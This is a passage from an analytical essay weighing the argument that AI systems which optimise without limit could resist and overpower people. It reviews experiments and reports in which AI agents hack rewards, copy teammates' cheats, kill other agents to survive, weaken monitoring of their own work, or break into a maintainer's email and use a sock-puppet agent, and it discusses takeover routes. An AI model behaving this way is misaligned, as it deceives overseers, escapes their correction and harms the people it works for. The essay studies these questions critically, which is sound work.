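The example of the land manager scored only on crops shows roughly how close to the maximum a system must get for the argument to apply. If the manager fell 1 per cent short of the highest possible score, it would still have cleared all but one hectare of forest. If it fell 10 per cent short, it would have left 10 hectares and a true value of 6.80, which is below the best possible 7.82 but tolerable. The unlimited losses in the theorems appear only as the system gets extremely close to the maximum. A system that maximises imperfectly can therefore still do serious harm, but how much depends on where it stops, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of perfect maximisers.

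In other cases, an agent needs to find only one or two harmful actions. The electricity-grid agent that Marklund and colleagues describe has to loosen some safety thresholds and alter a simulator. It could do both without comparing every possible version of the grid's software, even if its preferences about everything else were inconsistent. An agent could work out even more easily that it must stay switched on to finish a task.

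Step 5 is therefore more plausible if it requires only that an AI pursue a goal strongly and persistently in situations where that goal outweighs its other concerns. But defenders who adopt this weaker version can no longer derive an AI's behaviour from its capability, and have to show that training produces the dangerous kind of persistence.

### Whether training selects for persistence

MIRI argues that advanced AI will maximise something, because solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing. Plans in the real world keep going wrong, so an AI that finishes a large engineering project has to anticipate obstacles, find ways round them and keep working. The chess engine Stockfish does this when it adjusts its tactics to each of its opponent's moves while still aiming to win. Soares makes the same claim in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*,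 which treats earlier chatbots' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of desires as more or less the same fact.

Customers want AI that can do long tasks, so developers will train for it. MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead and acted more tenaciously than its predecessors. MIRI argues that to an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person blocking the path is an obstacle just as a wall is, and the skill that gets it past the wall also helps it get past the person.

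The link between long tasks and persistence is convincing, but persistence can be limited to obstacles within the task. The chess engine Stockfish plays to win every game, yet it does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer. A navigation app plans a journey of many hours and finds a new route whenever a road closes, but the driver can still turn it off. People who are good at long projects can also stop. A builder who has spent months working around late deliveries and bad weather will usually put down her tools if the client cancels the job, because she understands the job as something the client wants.

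Training could produce either sort of persistence, depending on what it rewards. Suppose one in every 100 training tasks includes an order to stop halfway.

| What the developers reward | Points for an agent that obeys | Points for an agent that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing every task, whatever the orders | 99 | 100 |
| Finishing, or stopping when told to | 100 | 99 |
| Finishing, with no orders to stop in training | 100 | 100 |

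The first policy teaches agents to ignore people, and the second teaches them to obey. Under the third, the two agents get the same scores, so what a new agent does when someone tells it to stop depends on how it generalises from the rest of its training.

The effects of commercial pressure are also mixed. Heylighen observes that users select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive and even sycophantic systems. Customers do want an agent that stops when told to, but they rarely need to tell it to stop and they notice every unfinished task, so they may reward persistence far more often than obedience.

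An explicit order to stop is also the easiest human restraint to train an AI to obey. Many others look like technical faults. A coding agent may be unable to open a file because a password has expired or because somebody decided it shouldn't have access, and the error message can be the same. If its developers reward it for finishing the task without checking how it opened the file, they are training it to get around deliberate restrictions as well as faults.

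## What tests and incidents show about current AI systems

Researchers have begun to check parts of the argument on language models by putting them to work in small simulated worlds, training them on flawed rewards, and giving them tests they could pass only by cheating. The results are relevant to steps 1 to 5, especially step 5, the claim that a system will pursue its goal without an internal limit. None of these experiments tests step 6, because nobody gave the models anything they could use to overpower people.

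### Overshooting a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether language models keep to targets they can overshoot, like the greenhouse's 20 degrees, over a long run. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two numbers.

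| Task | What the model should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Take a steady amount and leave enough to regrow | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini too little |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Top it up when random changes push it down | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Do the same for each, independently | Both models sometimes drove one quantity far above its target |
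| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | Divide the effort evenly | Both models tended to put everything into one total |

The failures usually began after a period of success. In one run GPT-4o mini kept two quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second when it was already high enough. By step 100 that quantity was 227 above its target of 100. In a worse run the model added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept raising the amount until it was adding 325 at a time. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target.

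The runs with two totals went wrong in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, shifted its effort towards the first total one unit at a time, and from step 11 put all of it there, ending with 1,076 in the first total and 154 in the second. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in one run even though its instructions said that balancing the totals was beneficial, but this hint did improve results overall.

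Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, but they publish their logs and print extracts from runs that went wrong. In a blog post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the runs would hide the failures, which start at different steps and affect different objectives. They add that some runs succeeded to the end, and that a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover. The variation between failures is a good reason not to average the runs, but the paper could still have included a count of how many of the ten failed. Without one, readers can't tell from the paper whether a run like the worst one is routine or rare.

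### Repetition or the pursuit of a goal

The models' behaviour in these runs lowered their scores, even though it looks like runaway maximisation. In the task with two targets, a model earns one point for each unit it adds, but when a quantity is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses ten points for every unit of the gap. At step 99 of the worst run, GPT-4o mini therefore earned 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000. In its lopsided run, Claude 3.5 Haiku earned roughly 254 points from harvesting, while an even split would have earned about 337. By the last step, it was also losing 460 points a step to imbalance penalties.

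GPT-4o mini did not act as if it were maximising the points for adding. The task set no limit on how much it could add, so a maximiser would have entered an enormous number at the first step, but the model went up by five at a time. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the results, that the models might have maximised one kind of reward and ignored the rest because they saw each kind separately, with no total.

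However, going up by five is a natural way to continue a list of numbers that has been going up by five. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start following the pattern of its own recent actions instead of its instructions. Other details fit this explanation. Near the end of the run that finished 227 above target, GPT-4o mini's additions went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. A maximiser would not have tapered off, and a competent controller would have dropped straight to zero. In the crop task, the same model began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation and was still doing so at step 100, when the crop was at its maximum of 20. Under the task's regrowth rule, it could by then have harvested 5 units every step without shrinking the crop.

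Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer three other hypotheses. The models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. Their training may have added different rewards together, which can make it acceptable to neglect one objective for another. Or long, repetitive exchanges may push a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract gives only the repetition hypothesis and leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several objectives.

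Repetition doesn't explain everything. In the printed extracts from the worst run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity within about 10 units of its target while the second kept growing, so it was still responding sensibly to part of the task. A model could do these tasks without seeing its history, so a simple test would be to show it only the current state. If it still escalated, it could not be copying its earlier actions.

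On balance, the experiment supports step 5 only weakly. It shows that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on targets alone. But an agent that gives up 110,000 points to gain 325 isn't pursuing its score, and the argument depends on a system being good at getting what it pursues. The experiment doesn't test steps 1 and 2, because the rewards covered everything that mattered in these tasks, or steps 3 and 4, because the models had no power to gain and no overseer to resist.

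The drift was easy to see because the target was a number. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define "goal drift" as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They warn that this can happen gradually, with only subtle changes in behaviour. An agent that managed a company's suppliers for months might drift just as far without anyone having a number to check.

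### Training on flawed rewards

The models in *BioBlue* saw their rewards as text and were not trained on the tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, by contrast, reports on language models trained with reinforcement learning in four games. Each game was built with a different kind of loophole, such as a proxy metric that the model could inflate or a chance to tamper with the reward itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

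This is good evidence for step 1 and for the beginning of step 2. But the researchers added the loopholes on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often real training contains them.

It also doesn't settle whether trained systems want reward, because Turner, who thinks they mostly don't, would expect the same result. Testing steps 3 and 4 would require different experiments, in which resources or freedom from oversight helped the model achieve some further goal.

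### Killing for energy in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for self-preservation in agents simulated on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and died if it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents' instructions included these rules but no goal. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being asked.

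In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the environment contained no more. Killing the other agent would at most roughly double an agent's remaining time. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test on eight models, then repeated it with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked under the standard instructions | Attacked when told it was a game |
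|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The other five models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. This table gives little support for Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked either.

In a second test, the agents had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, they had to cross poison that the instructions said would soon kill them. All the models except GPT-4o mini always complied when the path was safe. With poison in the way, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It stayed at 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

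The results show that some models will protect themselves, even violently, without instructions to survive. This supports step 3 less than it seems to, because instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will protect itself in order to achieve some other goal, and the agents in the first test had no other goal. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival habits that the models absorbed from human writing. If they are right, the behaviour has a different cause from the one in the argument, but it could make a system just as hard to switch off.

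The treasure test is also ambiguous. An agent that dies on the way to the treasure fails at the task, so an agent might turn back to avoid failing as well as to preserve itself. The three models that always went ahead did what they were told even though the predicted result was their own death, which is reassuring about step 4. However, no human in the simulation tried to stop or correct an agent, so the study didn't test that step directly.

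### What sensitivity to framing implies

Telling an agent that it is playing a game doesn't change how much energy it has or what happens when the energy runs out. An agent with a fixed goal of surviving in that world would have the same reason to attack whether or not it was told this. GPT-4o's change of behaviour is therefore evidence against a stable survival goal.

Masumori and Ikegami draw nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its aggression elsewhere reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the result fits at least as well with a model that behaves like a character in whatever kind of story it seems to be in. The standard prompts read like the start of a survival story. They describe attacking as a way to "kill other agents", list each agent's age as "steps survived", and include a request for its thoughts and feelings.

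The real change may also be smaller than these results suggest. Every percentage in these tests is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six under the standard instructions and once out of six in the game. Even if the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

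If the effect is real, an attack rate describes a model together with a prompt, not the model alone. Reassuring results would also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o refused to give people tumours when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer, but that was a response to one wording. A developer who wants to know how an agent will behave at work has to test it on similar work, and test it again when the instructions change.

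Framing effects weaken the case that current AI systems relentlessly pursue a single goal, but they don't make the systems safe. Millions of conversations will include many situations that testers never tried.

### Coherent preferences and incoherent errors

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models become more like maximisers as they grow. *Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that models' preferences become more coherent with scale. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) finds that models' mistakes become less coherent as they work on harder problems.

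Hägele and colleagues ask whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They divide its error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is random. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. Both have a total error of 16. The study measures "error-incoherence", the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should look more like the first.

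Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error was random. The same was true when comparing attempts at a single question, even though longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked one of the questions about being disconnected.

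As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, and random error came to dominate as the networks grew. They expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a goal nobody intended.

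This is some of the best evidence against step 5, but error-incoherence measures only the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" in this sense and still be a more dependable agent. Suppose a larger model cuts its squared bias from 50 to 2 and its variance from 50 to 8. Its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although it has become far less erratic. Something like this may have happened with the Qwen3 models, since their performance improved with size at every level of difficulty. If their total error fell while the random share of it rose, bias must have fallen faster than variance.

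Giving a wrong answer in a science quiz is also not the same as pursuing a rival goal. Most of the tests measure how consistently a model misses the right answer, and a model could be erratic at physics but very consistent about avoiding shutdown. For the open-ended safety questions, the study uses numerical representations of the answers to measure how much their meaning varies, but two answers could differ a good deal on that measure and still recommend the same action. Randomness may also not last as a safeguard, because developers can reduce it by combining several attempts, which lowered error-incoherence in the study.

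The two studies are compatible because one measures preferences and the other measures errors. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still lose track of a long programming task. *Utility Engineering* removes one objection to step 5, that language models have no consistent preferences. It doesn't show that models act on their preferences over long periods, and coherent preferences need not be dangerous. Neither study tests steps 1 to 4.

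### Cheating that spreads between agents

Random failures are less worrying if they do not spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to test whether failures spread this way. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them based on the model gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

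Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. It cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

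| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "rejected" by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |

The 33 per cent in the second row is surprising, because those agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced it to a statement in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents got the same statement, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement. Vaid interprets the statement as a kind of permission. The agents could also learn from it what the system would measure, and many then aimed for that measure even though doing so broke an explicit rule.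 On that reading, the result is a small, clear example of steps 1 and 2.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. A teammate's accepted cheat may signal that the group tolerates cheating, or it may show an agent code that works. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was recorded as accepted, which favours the first explanation. But many still copied it after a rejection, and showing lone agents a working cheat with no name attached raised cheating among them from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which favours the second.

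Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. A single planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was labelled. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Failures can build on one another in this way even if no single agent is persistent.

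But the agents did not cheat at every opportunity. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating spread to only 12 per cent of the network in the same period. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating did carry over in a separate experiment, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. A maximiser of test results would have cheated wherever cheating worked, with or without a bad example, so these results count against the strong form of step 5.

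Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Being able to cheat evidently doesn't make a model do so, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI. The agents that cheated broke a rule people had set, which partly supports step 4, but nobody tried to stop them and they did nothing to prevent anyone from doing so. They also didn't seek resources or power, so the results don't bear on step 3.

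### Incidents at OpenAI

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model after alignment tests. This supports the general worry behind step 1, that a leading company can train a capable model and find that it doesn't behave as intended. It is little evidence about steps 2 to 5, because a model can do poorly in such tests without seeking power or resisting anyone. Oversight worked in this case, since the company found the problem before release and kept control of the model.

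ABC News reported in October 2026 that some of OpenAI's agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, which the company suggested might be "benign" over-persistence. This is closer to step 4 than any of the experiments above, because the agents interfered with a real safeguard. If OpenAI's explanation is correct, the agents were only trying too hard to finish, which makes a plot to escape control less likely. But the incident would still be consistent with the argument, in which a system interferes with oversight because oversight is in the way.

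The two explanations predict different behaviour when monitoring doesn't slow the agent down. An agent that is merely over-persistent should leave the monitoring alone, but one that wants to avoid correction would still have a reason to weaken it.

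## From a system that resists control to a lasting catastrophe

Step 6 of the argument is that a system that resists people also defeats them, and that people can't undo the result. The earlier steps give a reason why a system would resist people, but they don't show that it could defeat companies, governments and the other AI systems that people could use against it. They also don't explain why people couldn't recover afterwards, as they could from a blackout.

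Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, defined this outcome, an AI takeover, in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In his definition, which Wells quotes in *Driverless* (2026), AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Many systems could cause a takeover together, and it need not kill anybody.

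### What it would take to prevail

A system that resists control could prevail more easily if AI improved faster than people could respond. MIRI points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human in three days. Go suits such rapid learning because a program can practise against itself millions of times, which isn't possible for overthrowing a government. But AI research happens mostly on computers. Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies are automating it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

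People usually respond to accidents, but rapid improvement in AI would leave them less time to do so. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people might contain even quite harmful failures, and that each one could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for instance, led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Carlsmith also warns that a system with bad long-term goals might behave well until seizing power was worth the risk, which might be long after its release. There might then be few early accidents to learn from.

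A developer can also run many copies of one model. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that all of them are willing is one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. If the company instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw that makes it willing to sabotage the company, the chance that every copy has the flaw is one in a thousand. Copies don't always behave alike, though. In Vaid's experiments, whether an agent cheated depended heavily on what it had seen other agents do.

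If hospitals, banks and power stations all relied on one model, turning it off would do immediate harm, and the people in charge might delay. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could destroy them all only by taking an extreme step such as shutting down the internet. The outcome would be irreversible only if people were unwilling or too disorganised to take that step in time. AI systems depend on people too, for electricity, new chips and repairs. As long as they do, a system that wrecked human society would soon stop working itself.

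People might also fail to unite. Christiano warned that an AI system could recruit human allies and turn groups against each other. It could also create confusion about whether AI, the government or technology companies were to blame, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

AI agents have already tried to manipulate people on a small scale. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's description of a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. The agent hid the evidence, broke into the email of the code's maintainer, and set up a second agent to pose as a user and call the request reasonable. This is good evidence for step 4, because the agent treated a person as an obstacle. But deceiving one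 volunteer or employee is much easier than defeating a government that is looking for the culprit.

A rogue system would face other AI systems as well as people. Carlsmith doubts that these other systems would be enough protection, because making a system safe may make it less capable and put its users at a disadvantage. He also considers a stalemate in which people share power with systems they can't remove, but questions whether it would last, since a system with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to gain more power.

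### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a probability for each stage of such a catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier stages have happened. It concerns AI agents that make plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy.

| Premise | Probability | Support from the unbounded-optimisation argument |
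|---|---|---|
| 1. Such agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | None |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Steps 1 to 5 |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Steps 3 to 5, for the motive |
| 5. This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | A motive, but not the ability |
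| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic fall in how good humanity's future could be | 95% | Steps 1 and 2, in part |

Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He regards all these numbers as unstable, and his low and high assumptions gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. Someone who now treated the first two premises as certain would get about 10 per cent by multiplying his original figures for the other four.

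Splitting an argument into many premises can make the combined probability too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and still got about 5 per cent. He would add a percentage point or two because this kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

The overall estimate depends heavily on premise 5. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, later assessed the same premises and gave this one a probability of 5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the earlier estimate. Their overall estimate was about 1 per cent.

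The argument from unbounded optimisation mainly supports premises 3 and 4. Incomplete objectives and a reason to resist correction would make safe agents harder to build, and the usefulness of resources would give unsafe agents a motive to seek power. Thorstad doubts that this motive is strong or general enough to support the argument. Premise 5 requires separate evidence about capabilities, defences and politics.

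Carlsmith also tried not to assume that AI systems maximise a score. His premises could all be true of agents with several limited goals, so his overall figure is not an estimate of the risk from unbounded optimisation.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set aside which systems people will build and consider optimisation without any limit on its power. They define Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it "to the extreme". They take no position on whether it is true, but set out a typical argument for it:

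1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives a system a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to the disruption, which gives the system a reason to get rid of them first.
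4. Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough system, because the world offers so many ways round them.

The paper illustrates the fourth premise with a robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had foreseen. Only one of these has to work, and if each had an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But the chances are not independent, because a system too weak to do one of these things is probably too weak to do the others, so the combined chance would be lower.

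Kovarik and colleagues then consider what a mathematical model would need in order to test this argument. They compare it to the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which nobody could test with a model in which the Moon stays still. A suitable model of AI risk would have to meet these conditions:

- Things people care about are not basic parts of the model, as they would be if the agent had an action labelled "harm".
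- The agent can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one of the four ways round its restrictions.
- The model's designers tried to make it reasonably accurate.

To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it was nearly optimal. The other conditions make this much harder. The real world meets all of those conditions but not this one. The land example meets this one easily but fails most of the others, since forest is just a number in it and the manager can't deceive anyone or copy itself. Simple models like the land example can show how an omitted value collapses, but not whether human restrictions would hold.

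Kovarik and colleagues conclude that formal testing might be extremely difficult, and that experiments might require building the dangerous systems themselves. They allow that researchers could still learn something by studying parts of the problem separately. The difficulty of testing the law is not evidence for it, because it makes the law as hard to confirm as to refute. Even if the law were true, real systems might never optimise hard enough for it to matter.

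### Whether losing control would mean extinction

MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Christiano thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable. Wells also quotes him as saying that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived.

An AI might kill people by taking the resources they need to live. It might also kill them because it expected them to fight back or build a rival. Kovarik and colleagues compare this motive to executing a criminal because it takes fewer resources than keeping one in jail.

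A system that could expand into space could spare people by giving up very little of what it had. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system able to collect all that light would lose only that fraction by leaving the Earth alone. A maximiser with no concern for people would still take the Earth's share. One whose score rose in proportion to the energy it used would leave the Earth alone if it gave human survival just a millionth of the weight of its main goal. Sparing people would use up a much larger share early on, when the system had only the Earth's resources and people could still threaten it.

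Soares and Christiano argued in 2023 about whether an AI that took over would kill people, in the LessWrong comments under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares maintained that an AI indifferent to people would have better uses for their resources. Christiano replied that a takeover might well kill billions, but put the chance nearer 50 than 99 per cent. He estimated that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even very slight concern for people could save them. Soares doubted that an AI would have the right kind of concern. He thought it might care slightly about something that only resembles human welfare, and satisfy that concern in a way people would hate.

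Christiano's figures weaken the inference from competition for resources to extinction, but a violent struggle for control could still occur. The figures are most reassuring if the AI has mixed goals, as a system trained on human writing might, because those goals could include a slight concern for people. An AI whose objective leaves people out entirely would have no such concern, so extinction is most likely in the purest version of the unbounded-optimisation argument.

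Trade offers weaker protection. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with others, but this offers little safety if the stronger party can use force instead, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. If a field could either feed a worker or power machines that did more work, a system that controlled the field would have no economic reason to feed the worker.

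In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. AI systems that ran new factories in orbit might become much more powerful without reducing anyone's control over life on Earth. In the sense that matters for the argument, disempowerment means losing all say in the long-term future, which could happen even if people kept their homes, jobs and everyday choices.

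Some people doubt that even permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because the AI systems might be happy or share enough human values to create a good future. The superforecasters put the probability that it would be a catastrophe at only 40 per cent. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them.

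### Institutions and the pace of adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it like a separate species. It finds that adoption lags invention by decades in the fields it reviews.

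This can be used as an objection to step 6, because clever plans don't bring power without money, permission, equipment and people willing to cooperate. Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence against very rapid improvement. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

A defender can reply that these delays apply to technology that people choose to adopt, and that a system seizing power would not need to be adopted. Christiano thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), Häggström summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a group of agents inside an AI company takes over the company and copies itself out before anyone has decided to adopt it.

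The reply is convincing for computer networks, which an attacker can reach quickly, but less so for the physical world. A system would still need people or robots to run power stations and make chips, and the time it takes to build enough robots gives people some protection. The rapid spread of AI agents through companies and public services, however, makes a takeover easier. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better security and the ability to run essential services without AI would make step 6 less likely, whatever goals a system had.

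### Current estimates

Recent estimates cover different events and different periods. Field reports that Christiano warned in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

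Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. MIRI quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One was a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and the other, from April 2024, put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent.

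| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Above 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | Ten years | Above 10% |

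Christiano's two figures, a 10 per cent risk over one year and an even chance over three, are compatible. A steady risk of 10 per cent a year would come to only 27 per cent over three years, and an even chance over three years works out at about 21 per cent a year. But he gave the higher figure on the assumption that nobody slows down, and on that assumption he also put the one-year risk well above 10 per cent.

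Takeover and extinction are easy to confuse because people use "existential risk" for both. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction from AI, whereas Carlsmith's term "existential catastrophe" includes futures in which people survive without power. Someone could consistently assign a probability of 30 per cent to takeover and 10 per cent to extinction.

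Forecasts of rapid AI progress are a separate kind of estimate. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress that takes AI beyond any human expert, before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. They also disagree about how well such systems would treat people. Someone who gave an explosion a 20 per cent chance, and a bad outcome a 50 per cent chance if it happened, would put the overall chance of a bad outcome from an explosion at 10 per cent. Someone who swapped the two figures would reach the same total for very different reasons.

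None of these published estimates gives a separate figure for unbounded optimisation. Estimates of extinction from AI could include cases where people use it to make weapons, and Franzen worries more about people using AI to harm others than about AI killing everyone. Christiano's definition of takeover requires AI systems that pursue goals, but they needn't pursue them without limit. Someone who put the probability of takeover at 10 per cent, and thought a fifth of that risk came from unbounded optimisation, would put the risk from this mechanism at 2 per cent.

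These estimates also depend on what people do. Christiano's estimate for the next three years would fall if governments slowed AI development, even though a system with an unlimited goal would be no safer.

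## How this account differs from other accounts of losing control

People could lose control of advanced AI even if nobody built a system that pursued a goal without limit. Researchers have described several other ways it could happen, and a safeguard that works against one may be useless against another. The table compares these other routes with the argument from unbounded optimisation.

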